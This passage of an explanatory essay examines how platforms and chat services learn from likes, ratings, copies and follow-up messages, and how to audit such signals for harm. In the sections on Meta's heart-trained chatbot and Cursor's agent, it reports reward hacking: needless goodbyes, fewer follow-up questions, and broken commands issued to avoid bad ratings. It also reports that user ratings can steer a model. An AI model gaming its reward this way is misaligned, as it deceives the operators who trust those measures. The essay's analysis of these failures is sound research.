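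Coordinated liking does the opposite, by making a harmful post look welcome. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a NATO research centre bought fake engagement on seven platforms in late 2025. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports that more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 reactions and other interactions, and that most of the platforms had left the majority in place four weeks later. Ignoring new accounts offers limited protection. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, that Meta believes someone was probably storing until they looked old enough to use.

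Deleting fake likes later doesn't undo their effect, because they may have already led real people to like the same items. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a second music experiment, with 12,207 participants, in which researchers secretly reversed the popularity shown for each song. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

A stronger defence is to rely on reactions from users the platform picked at random to see the post, with the like count hidden. Organisers can't choose who those users are. A group of 500 people on a platform with 10 million users would make up about one in 20,000 of these viewers, so even if every member who saw the post reported it, its report rate would rise by only 0.005 percentage points. However, few users see a post this way, so the estimates are noisy and the choice of prior is important.

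Some coordination is benign. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Some campaigns promote authors whom readers believe the algorithm suppresses. In simulations with data from the book site Goodreads, such a campaign improved recommendations for readers with niche tastes and barely changed overall accuracy. A platform that discounted every coordinated reaction would lose that benefit and would also ignore a victim's friends who all report the same threat. A smear campaign produces much the same pattern of reports, so someone has to read the post to tell the two apart.

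Chat services have a similar weakness. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that ratings from ordinary accounts can change a model's behaviour for all its users.

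## Learning from user reactions in chat systems

A chat user normally sees one reply at a time, so the service has little position bias to correct. The bigger problem is that most people read a reply without reacting. Some recorded reactions are deliberate judgments, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a heart. The rest are by-products of use, such as copying the text, regenerating the reply, rephrasing the question, continuing the conversation or returning another day.

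None of these signals is a judgement about harm. People copy text they plan to use, possibly in a phishing email. They regenerate a reply because it was wrong, or because they want a second version of a story. A long conversation may mean that the user is absorbed, or that they needed five attempts to get one table right. Return visits matter most to the business, but it is hard to tell which of a month's replies brought the user back. Rephrasing is more informative because the user often explains what was wrong.

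Users rarely express satisfaction in their messages to chat systems, but star ratings can be mostly positive. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again with some feedback in 26.5% of messages, repeated the request unchanged in 4.8%, and expressed satisfaction in only 1.25%. The companion app Chai asks for a rating on 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings it gets are the maximum of four stars.

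### Why volunteered ratings differ from a random sample

Suppose a service sends a million replies and 90% of them satisfy the user. If 0.5% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 3% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the service collects 4,500 positive ratings and 3,000 negative ones. Its ratings are 60% positive, although 90% of replies satisfied the user. Ten million replies would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 60%. If the service instead asked users about a random sample of 400 replies and every user answered, the result would be within about 3 percentage points of the true figure.

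Schnabel and colleagues used a small random sample to correct the same bias in song ratings. A chat service can ask for ratings at random times, but users choose whether to answer, so the ratings are still self-selected.

Subject matter also affects whether users react. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, called a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of replies get one. These replies cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and help with personal writing, and often come at the end of a friendly chat. A correct answer about tax may be just as useful but get no reaction.

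Biased ratings can still help compare two versions of a model, as long as the same kinds of people rate both for the same reasons. That condition fails if the new version changes what prompts people to rate, for instance by saying goodbye more often.

### From a reaction to a changed model

Engineers can use reactions to change a chat system's replies in three steps. They first label each logged reply, such as 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. They then train a reward model to predict that label from the conversation and the reply. Finally, they either have the chat model write several candidate replies and send the one with the highest predicted score, which leaves its parameters unchanged, or update its parameters through reinforcement learning on the scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

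Conventional reward models learn from raters who compare two replies to the same prompt. User logs rarely contain such pairs, so a reward model trained on them may learn which conversations attract hearts instead of which replies deserve them. Han and colleagues tested the effect of missing pairs by randomly discarding one reply from each pair in a public dataset. The resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply. This suggests that missing pairs alone do little harm, but random discarding also ensures that the prompt doesn't predict the label. In real logs, the prompt does predict the label because some subjects attract far more hearts than others.

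### Chai's engagement-trained chatbots, 2023

On Chai, people talk to bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argued that the critical property of such a bot is how engaging it is, and they trained for that directly. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on novels and other literature, then trained much smaller reward models on users' reactions to its replies.

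One label was whether the conversation continued. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages, so in a conversation with ten replies, the first eight were positive examples and the last two negative. A satisfying goodbye was therefore labeled negative, just like a reply that bored the user into leaving. A second label was whether the user had regenerated the reply. By default, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time and the reward model chose one, so the chat model never changed.

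The best system raised average conversation length by up to 70%. The researchers didn't train on retention, which takes a month to measure, but they compared it across groups of new users. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
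| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The second reward model hardly lengthened conversations, yet it improved retention twice as much as the first. The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 percentage points, too small to explain the difference. Conversation length therefore didn't predict even retention well. It also depends on things unrelated to the content of the reply, since conversations became 3% shorter when the engineers added one second of delay.

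Star ratings helped less. A reward model that predicted three or more stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted four stars had no clear effect. When nearly every rating is the maximum, most of the information is in the few low ones.

Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether the more engaging replies were worse for anyone. Pang, Roller and colleagues made a similar change to BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, and checked for bad behaviour (*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, 2023). They trained reward models on 3.1 million BlenderBot messages and used them to choose among 20 candidate replies. Choosing replies that users were likely to answer raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words cut controversial replies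 to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%.

Crowdworkers preferred the joyful version to the original by 9.5 percentage points, but had no clear preference between the original and the version trained to get an answer. A language model classified replies by whether they were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. Fewer controversial replies are not always better, since a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects that users want to discuss, as Pang and colleagues point out.

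### Training on Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with return visits. When the share of a user's first-day replies that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and cheerful people may be more likely both to tap hearts and to come back.

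The engineers trained the reward model on a million replies. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled replies with one until these made up 10% of the data. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. However, the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so the engineers left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

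They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. In all three, a helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward had a weight of 0.3, both learned from expert annotators.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate, live test | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
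| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies that broke safety rules | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live test covered about a million prompts per version. At a baseline of one heart per 1,000 replies, the gains amount to roughly 97 extra hearts for the moderate version and 280 for the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one person can send many, so the true intervals are probably wider. The moderate result could easily be chance, while the aggressive result is much less likely to be.

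Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also began to end conversations for no reason. In one example, the user typed gibberish several times, and each time the model wished them well and said goodbye. This happened because replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

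This is *reward hacking*, in which training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Chai's continuation label penalised the last replies of every conversation, while Meta's hearts rewarded them. By the paper's own measures, helpfulness fell by 16% in the aggressive version and safety violations rose slightly in both versions, although its introduction describes the gain in hearts as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version and suggested counting predicted hearts only when a reply has already scored well for helpfulness, so that a needless goodbye would get no reward.

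### ImplicitRM and the meaning of an uncopied reply

The heart model treats every reply without a heart as a negative example, although many of those replies pleased their users. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct this with a method called ImplicitRM, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They use copying as their example and describe it as a product:

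Y = Y* × T

Y is 1 if the user copied the reply, Y* is 1 if the reply satisfied the user, and T is 1 if the user would copy a reply that satisfied them. The service records only Y. The formula resembles C = S × R, but here the user has certainly seen the reply and may not bother to copy it even if satisfied. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it.

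The two hidden variables divide replies into four groups. Suppose that, for one prompt and reply, the user has a 0.6 chance of being satisfied and a 0.2 chance of being disposed to act (the *action propensity*).

| Satisfied (Y*) | Disposed to act (T) | Copied (Y) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
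| No | No | No | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

If the user copied the reply, it must belong to the first group. If not, it belongs to one of the other three, whose probabilities add up to 0.88. The chance that an uncopied reply satisfied the user is therefore

0.48 / 0.88 ≈ 55%

Treating it as a failure would be wrong more than half the time. If the action propensity were 0.9, as it might be for a code snippet, the same calculation would give 0.06/0.46, or 13%, so not copying would be good evidence of dissatisfaction.

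ImplicitRM trains two estimators together, one for the chance of satisfaction and one for the action propensity. Each round uses their current estimates to compute the probabilities of the four groups, then holds those probabilities fixed and uses them as labels. In the example, an uncopied reply is labelled 0.55 satisfied and 0.45 dissatisfied for the satisfaction estimator, and 0.09 disposed to act and 0.91 not disposed to act for the propensity estimator. A copied reply is labelled 1 for both. The next round starts from the updated estimators, much as in expectation-maximisation for click models. After training, the satisfaction estimator becomes the reward model.

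Among 100 such replies, users would copy 12, and the 88 uncopied replies would together count as 48 satisfied users. The total of 60 matches the true rate of 0.6. Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is likewise correct on average if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones.

The proof doesn't show that training will find the true probabilities. If the chance of satisfaction were 0.2 and the action propensity 0.6, users would still copy 12 replies in 100, but only 9% of the uncopied replies would have satisfied the user. The copying rate for this reply can't distinguish the two cases, so the method has to rely on patterns across different prompts and replies, as two-tower click models do. It also assumes that people disposed to copy are no more likely to be satisfied than others shown the same reply.

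Wang and colleagues simulated the copying in their experiments. They took three datasets with quality or harm labels, turned each label into a simulated user's satisfaction, and hid some of the satisfied cases to imitate people who don't act. They then checked how well each method recovered the original labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which grades the severity of harm in each reply, ImplicitRM explained 79% of the variation in the labels, compared with 55% for a model that treated every uncopied reply as a failure and 75% for the best alternative. On HelpSteer, which rates helpfulness, the figures were 31%, 12% and 28%, in the same order.

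They also used the harm-trained reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.93 with ImplicitRM and 0.84 with the simple approach, as judged by another language model.

These results show that the method can recover a label when the simulated reactions depend on it, but not that copying reveals whether a reply is harmful. The simulated users in the safety experiment were satisfied by the less harmful replies, so their reactions already depended on harm. A real person who asks how to hide malware from antivirus software will copy the answer if it works, and ImplicitRM would count that as a definite success.

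The simulation also leaves the method's main idea largely untested. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers hid satisfied cases at random until a chosen share remained, whereas real users copy some kinds of reply far more than others. Each reply also had a single label, so simulated users could not disagree about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real copies can be noisy, for example because of misclicks. Several of them work for Xiaohongshu, which presumably has the logs needed to test the method on real users.

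### Replies and rephrasings as training signals

Follow-up messages contain more information than copies or hearts, and researchers have tried several ways of training on them. The most direct is to turn each message into a rating. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how satisfied WildChat users were with a reply, based on their next message. In a sample of 10,000, about 82% of these messages expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After discarding the unclear cases and recovering some implicit praise, they had about 186,000 labelled replies. Reward models trained on these labels, without any paired comparisons, performed about as well as conventional ones on several standard tests.

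When a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, the user often complains, and the complaint becomes a bad rating for the refusal. Peng and colleagues found and fixed about 572 such labels, roughly 0.3% of the data. The correction raised the share of test cases in which their smaller reward model preferred the proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. On harmless requests, however, the model's accuracy at preferring the helpful answer fell from 97% to 72%. Overall quality scores would barely reveal either change, since the two versions differed by about one percentage point or less on maths, code and ordinary chat.

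*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. The researchers therefore focused on complaints. They used a stronger model to write better replies, either from the original request alone or with the complaint as a guide, and trained smaller models on the results.

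Training one small model on user complaints from WildChat raised its score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, from 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which makes its responses worse when the request is already clear.

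Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute much of the problem to evaluation. They planted errors in good answers and asked two models to improve the answers, with and without feedback on the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. With complaints from real conversations, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%, respectively.

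They then took the real cases in which only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which answer was better. It picked the corrected answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A company that relied on such a judge could throw away a useful signal. The evidence from planted errors is firmer, because people agreed closely with the automatic check of whether an error was fixed, but agreed with it only weakly on real conversations. The automatic filter classed only 48% of real feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest was personal, such as wanting a vegan pasta recipe.

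Jin and colleagues keep some of that personal information. Their method rewrites a reply to follow the user's feedback, then gives the model a summary of that user's preferences and trains it to prefer the rewrite. It discards any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original, partly to guard against harmful requests. In a separate test with simulated users who pointed out errors in maths solutions, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

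A newer method does without a reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability the model gave each word of its reply with the probability it would have given that word had it known the user's next message:

training signal for a word = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "Yes, water is wet", and complains about the extra words. If the complaint lowers the probability of continuing after "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.15, the signal is log(0.15/0.6), or about −1.4, and training makes the extra words less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly change and training has almost no effect.

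Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 real conversations selected for feedback improved its scores on all five main tests, in one case from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains and slightly reduced performance on maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. If a user follows a refusal with "just answer the question", the training signal is likely to penalise the refusal.

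Some companies already train on live user reactions. The coding tool Cursor suggests edits as programmers type, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes learning from which suggestions users accept. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) extends the approach to an agent that makes larger changes to code. The company releases a new version every five hours, according to a summary by daily.dev, a developer news site. Users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

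The agent also found ways to avoid bad ratings. It sometimes issued broken commands, which avoided the penalty for a bad edit, and it delayed risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Meta's chatbot, which was trained on heart reactions, had instead learned to ask too few questions.

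## Checking the signals against human judgements of harm

A perfect correction for exposure recovers R, the reaction people would have to an item if they saw it, but not H, whether the item is harmful. Suppose people click 12% of the harmful items they see and 8% of the harmless ones. If the platform knows the exact probability that each item is seen, its corrected click rates will be 12% and 8%, and a ranker that sorts by them will put the harmful items first. More click data will make the estimates more precise without changing that order.

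As with likes on suspected misinformation, the correction can also undo a safety measure. If only half of users saw the harmful items and everyone saw the harmless ones, the raw click rates would be 6% for the harmful items and 8% for the harmless ones. Ranking by these rates would put the harmless items first, but the correction would reverse that safer order.

Clicks also help little in finding harmful items. If 1% of items are harmful, people see all items equally often, and the click rates are 12% for harmful items and 8% for the rest, then harmful items get about 1.5% of the clicks. A clicked item is therefore only slightly more likely to be harmful than an item picked at random. The platform also can't measure the two click rates until people have judged which items are harmful.

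### Corrected clicks and expert ratings at Baidu

Search engines offer a partial test, because researchers can compare corrected clicks with experts' ratings of how relevant the results are. This comparison can show whether a better estimate of what people would click brings a ranker closer to what people judge to be good, although the ratings measure relevance rather than harm.

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, tried this on a public dataset from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Its creators had reported that four standard corrections did no better overall than raw clicks. Hager and colleagues noticed that a random order scored higher than any of those rankers, and that placeholder entries made up about a fifth of the data. They cleaned a sample, trained new rankers on about 1.8 million searches, and scored them on 6,985 queries whose results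 experts had rated from 0 to 4.

The table shows their results for language models trained from scratch. The ranking score adds up the expert ratings of the top ten results, with more weight on those nearer the top. "Dual learning" estimates visibility and relevance together.

| How the model learns | Correction | Ranking score (higher is better) | Click prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
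| One result at a time | None | 7.25 | 0.227 |
| One result at a time | Two-tower | 7.46 | 0.218 |
| One result at a time | Inverse-propensity weights | 6.30 | 0.222 |
| Whole page together | None | 8.48 | n/a |
| Whole page together | Inverse-propensity weights | 7.45 | n/a |
| Whole page together | Dual learning | 7.80 | n/a |

Among the models that learned from one result at a time, weighting improved click prediction but worsened the ranking, which scored below a random order (about 6.7). The best ranker used no correction. In a second comparison, with smaller models and ready-made features, every correction the researchers could check improved click prediction, but the ranking improved very little or not at all. BM25, an old word-matching formula, beat every click-trained model in that comparison.

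Position bias was certainly present, since four ways of estimating it gave similar answers. But the test may have understated how well the corrections work. Only 12.7% of the rated queries appeared in the training clicks, and the experts rated results drawn from the top 1,000, while users had seen about ten. Hager and colleagues also raise the possibility that users and experts disagree about which results are relevant. That disagreement would be the gap between R and human judgement, which correcting for exposure could not close.

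*Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (2024) offers another possible explanation. Baidu's own ranker agreed with the experts far better than chance, so position and relevance are probably correlated in the data. Hager and colleagues found in later work on two-tower models that this correlation causes problems mainly when the model can't represent how users really behave, so it may be only part of the explanation.

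*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared rankers trained on clicks with rankers trained on a language model's relevance labels, using Baidu data and a second search dataset. Clicks worked better for common queries and labels for less common ones. Clicks seemed to carry more information about a page's quality and authority, while labels were better at separating relevant pages from irrelevant ones. Training on both improved results for common and rare queries. This is some evidence that clicks and judgements differ even about relevance, where users and raters want much the same thing, so they probably don't agree any better about harm.

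### When engagement tracks what is good for users

Several economic models describe when a platform can safely read welfare from behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give each user an impulsive self and a considered one. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which they call *moreishness*. The considered self stays interested with probability q, called *span*. An item is worth v on average while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. The user can leave only when both selves are done:

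average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items they watched after they would rather have stopped. With v = 3 and W = 1, two quite different changes lengthen the session by the same amount.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
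| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds real interest longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |

The two changes would score the same in an A/B test that measured session length. If the platform kept making its content more moreish, sessions would grow and the results would look excellent for a long time. At 15 items per session the net benefit would reach zero, and beyond that the user would quit the platform.

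Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span but a lower value per item. The second case can occur even when users don't act on impulse. For example, if we subtract 1 per video for the user's time, a repair tutorial stretched over ten videos worth 1.5 each gives a net benefit of 5, while five videos worth 3 each give 10.

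They also show when engagement works well. If no content has moreishness above α, and every item's average value is within β of a typical value v₀, then choosing the most engaging content costs the user at most

2β × (session length with the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and a session of five items, the loss is at most 1.16 out of a benefit of about 10. A library of short language lessons might meet these conditions, but a feed that mixes lessons with gossip and fights probably won't, because its items differ so much in both respects.

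A platform can't observe p or q, but it can ask users how they feel after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming. Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are more consistent and easier to predict than considered ones, so a model trained to predict behaviour will tend to favour them. All of this concerns the user's own welfare, and the formulas leave out harm to other people, such as the boy whose classmate filmed him crying.

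*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) finds a gap between engagement and welfare even when users always pick what they like best. On each visit, the user sees two recommendations and chooses one or neither. Popular items are fairly good for everyone, while niche items are wonderful for a few users and poor for the rest. Every click counts the same, however much the user likes the item. If few enough users love the niche items, showing only popular items gets the most clicks.

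The proposed alternative starts by showing each user one item of each kind, then stops showing the niche kind to users who don't seem to want it. When the platform values each visit at 99% of the one before, this raises users' total benefit by 53.4% and lowers engagement by 0.12%. If the platform values only the current visit, users' total benefit rises by 29.3% and engagement falls by 10.6%.

The gap is so large because engagement has an upper limit, while enjoyment doesn't. In the paper's example, users who see only popular items pick something 84% of the time and get an average benefit of 1.86. If one user in 100 finds a niche worth 99, the average benefit rises by about 1, while average engagement can rise by at most 0.16 percentage points. The model assumes that the rarer the fans are, the more each of them enjoys the niche, and the 53% figure depends heavily on this assumption. It seems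 safer to conclude that trying a second kind of item sacrifices little.

Cunningham's account is the easiest to apply to harm, because it needs only covariances. Cunningham (2023), in *Thinking About Tradeoffs?*, works out what happens to one outcome when a platform selects items by a score that may reflect another. If the outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, then

average harm of the selected items, relative to all items = k × Cov(harm, score)/SD(score)

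where k depends only on how selective the platform is, and is about 1.75 when it shows the top tenth. Suppose predicted engagement and predicted harm have a correlation of 0.3. The top tenth by engagement is then 0.53 standard deviations more harmful than average. With a correlation of −0.3 it would be 0.53 less harmful, and ranking by engagement would protect users without anyone intending it.

A platform that predicts harm can also subtract the prediction from the score. In the first case, subtracting 0.3 times the predicted harm (with score and predicted harm both measured in standard deviations) brings the covariance to zero, and the selected items lose less than 5% of their engagement advantage. These figures are only a first approximation, because real harm is rare and uneven rather than normally distributed. The harm prediction also has to come from labels.

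The sign of the covariance depends on the kind of harm. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham separates low-quality material, such as clickbait and scams, from sensitive material, such as hate speech and nudity. Both can be engaging, but low-quality material tends to drive users away eventually, so a company that watches retention has a reason to find it. Sensitive material often keeps users coming back, and they often say they like it, so retention data and satisfaction surveys can both miss it.

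### Anchoring the other signals to one that people trust

Platforms usually trust one signal more than the others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) call this signal an *anchor* and use it to estimate how strongly the other signals indicate that users value something. They applied the method to Twitter notifications that recommended tweets, using the "See less often" button as the anchor. They assumed that users never press it on a notification they value.

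A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose users value half of all notifications and press the button on 1% of them. Every press falls on the unwanted half, so users press it on 2% of unwanted notifications. If they press it on 0.14% of the notifications they reply to, then

share of those notifications that are unwanted = 0.14% / 2% = 7%

and the other 93% are valued. A reply is therefore strong evidence of value.

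The division assumes that someone who replies to an unwanted notification is as likely to press the button as anyone else who gets one. The equivalent assumption fails for clicks, because people often open a tweet before deciding they don't want it. Suppose people press the button on 1.4% of the notifications they click. The same division would give an estimate that 70% of those notifications are unwanted. If people actually press it on 4% of the unwanted notifications they open, the correct figure is 35%.

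Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with the real data. Their first realistic model estimated a 32% chance that a user valued a clicked notification, below the 50% they had assumed for notifications in general. When they changed the model so that clicking and opening could affect use of the button, the estimate rose to 65%. The estimate for replies was 93%.

The key assumption is that the anchor's meaning is known and doesn't depend on what else the user did. A press has to mean "unwanted" whether or not the user read the tweet. It must also provide information about value that the other actions don't, and it must come after those actions and not cause them. To fill in the remaining numbers, the researchers assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen, a step they call heuristic. They checked that the resulting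 order of signals looked sensible, but didn't compare it with surveys or harm labels.

The choice of anchor determines what every other signal is taken to measure. "See less often" measures dislike, so racist jokes would look valuable in a group that enjoys them. For harassment, a report from the person targeted would be a better anchor. A platform can also check how often the anchor indicates harm. If people label a random sample of reported posts and find that 40% are harmful, the platform can use that figure instead of assuming one near 100%.

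### Drawing and labelling an audit sample

An *audit sample* is a random sample of items or conversations that people label for harm in order to check a proxy. It must include items that nobody reported. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) point out in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that a small fraction of users often supplies most of the engagement, a problem that random selection avoids.

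To measure how much harm people see, the platform should sample views, so that a post with a million views is a thousand times as likely to enter the sample as one with a thousand. To learn whether its ranker favours harmful posts, it should also sample candidate posts that the ranker rejected. Suppose harmful and harmless candidates have the same predicted click rates, spread evenly from 0 to 20%, and the platform shows harmless posts above 10% but harmful ones only above 15%. Among the posts that people see, the average predicted click rate is then 17.5% for harmful posts and 15% for harmless ones. Harmful posts look more engaging only because they had to pass a higher threshold. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues warn against inferring the relationship between harm and engagement from a ranked feed.

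Once the candidates are labelled, the platform can group them by predicted engagement and plot the percentage of each group that is harmful. If that percentage rises with predicted engagement, a ranker that sorts by engagement will favour harmful candidates. The Integrity Institute's *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* says every platform could publish this chart.

At least two people should label each item separately, without seeing its likes, its reports or the other person's answer. Suppose two raters each call 30 posts in 1,000 harmful, and agree on 18 of them. They give the same answer on 97.6% of posts, which sounds excellent, but two people who each picked 30 posts at random would agree on 94.2%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

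(0.976 − 0.942)/(1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.59

The two raters called 42 posts harmful between them but agreed on only 18. The platform should read the other 24 before counting a signal's failure to flag them as an error, because the written definition of harm may be unclear, or one rater may know a dialect that the other doesn't. Labels can also be wrong when agreement is high, since both raters can miss the same coded slur.

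The platform can then compare the labels with the signal. Suppose it flags any view of a post whose corrected report rate passes some threshold. In a million views, the true picture might be this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,500 | 15,800 | 26,300 |
| Harmless | 19,500 | 954,200 | 973,700 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful views that the signal flags, here 40%. *Precision* is the share of flagged views that are harmful, here 35%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless views that the signal does not flag, here 98%.

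Filling in that table requires labels for both flagged and unflagged views. If raters check 500 flagged views and 2,000 unflagged ones, they should find about 175 harmful views in the first group and 33 in the second. Weighting each group by its share of all views gives a prevalence of 3% × 35% + 97% × 1.65%, or about 2.65%, and a sensitivity of about 40%. Ten more harmful views in the unflagged sample would raise the estimated prevalence to 3.1%, while ten more in the flagged sample would raise it only to 2.7%. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go into unflagged views.

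The platform should repeat the calculation for each topic and group of users, because an overall average can hide poor detection in one of them. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful posts, 600 are in a language where the signal catches 60% and 400 are in one where it catches 10%. Overall sensitivity is 40%, although the signal misses 90% of the harmful posts in the second language. If the mix shifts so that 800 posts are in the second language, overall sensitivity falls to 20%, even though the signal's sensitivity in each language is unchanged.

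An engagement signal can be higher or lower for sensitive content, depending on the topic. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) matched film ratings and likes on fan fiction with content warnings. Films with warnings for blood or gore averaged 0.15 stars lower than other films, while those with warnings for alcohol abuse averaged 0.06 stars higher. Fan fiction stories with a pornography warning had about 35 more likes than other stories, and those with a death warning had 40 fewer. A content warning isn't a harm label, and the comparison doesn't adjust for differences in who saw each film or story. Still, a single rule that treats popular content as safe would be wrong for some of these categories.

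### Correcting prevalence

Between audits, a platform can estimate prevalence from the share of views it flags. That share includes the harmful views it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The signal flagged 3% of views, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98%, so the corrected estimate of the harmful share is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.40 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.38, or 2.6%. In every million views, the signal missed 15,800 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 19,500 harmless ones, and the flagged share was close to the corrected estimate only because these errors nearly cancelled out.

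The formula fails if sensitivity changes and the platform doesn't notice. Suppose a redesign hides the report button, and sensitivity halves to 20%. The flagged share falls from 3% to about 2.5%, although the amount of harm hasn't changed. A team that still used the old sensitivity would estimate prevalence at about 1.2% and might announce that harm had halved.

Small errors in the specificity estimate matter just as much, because harmless views are so numerous. If specificity is actually 97.5% instead of 98%, the same 3% flag rate implies a prevalence of 1.3%.

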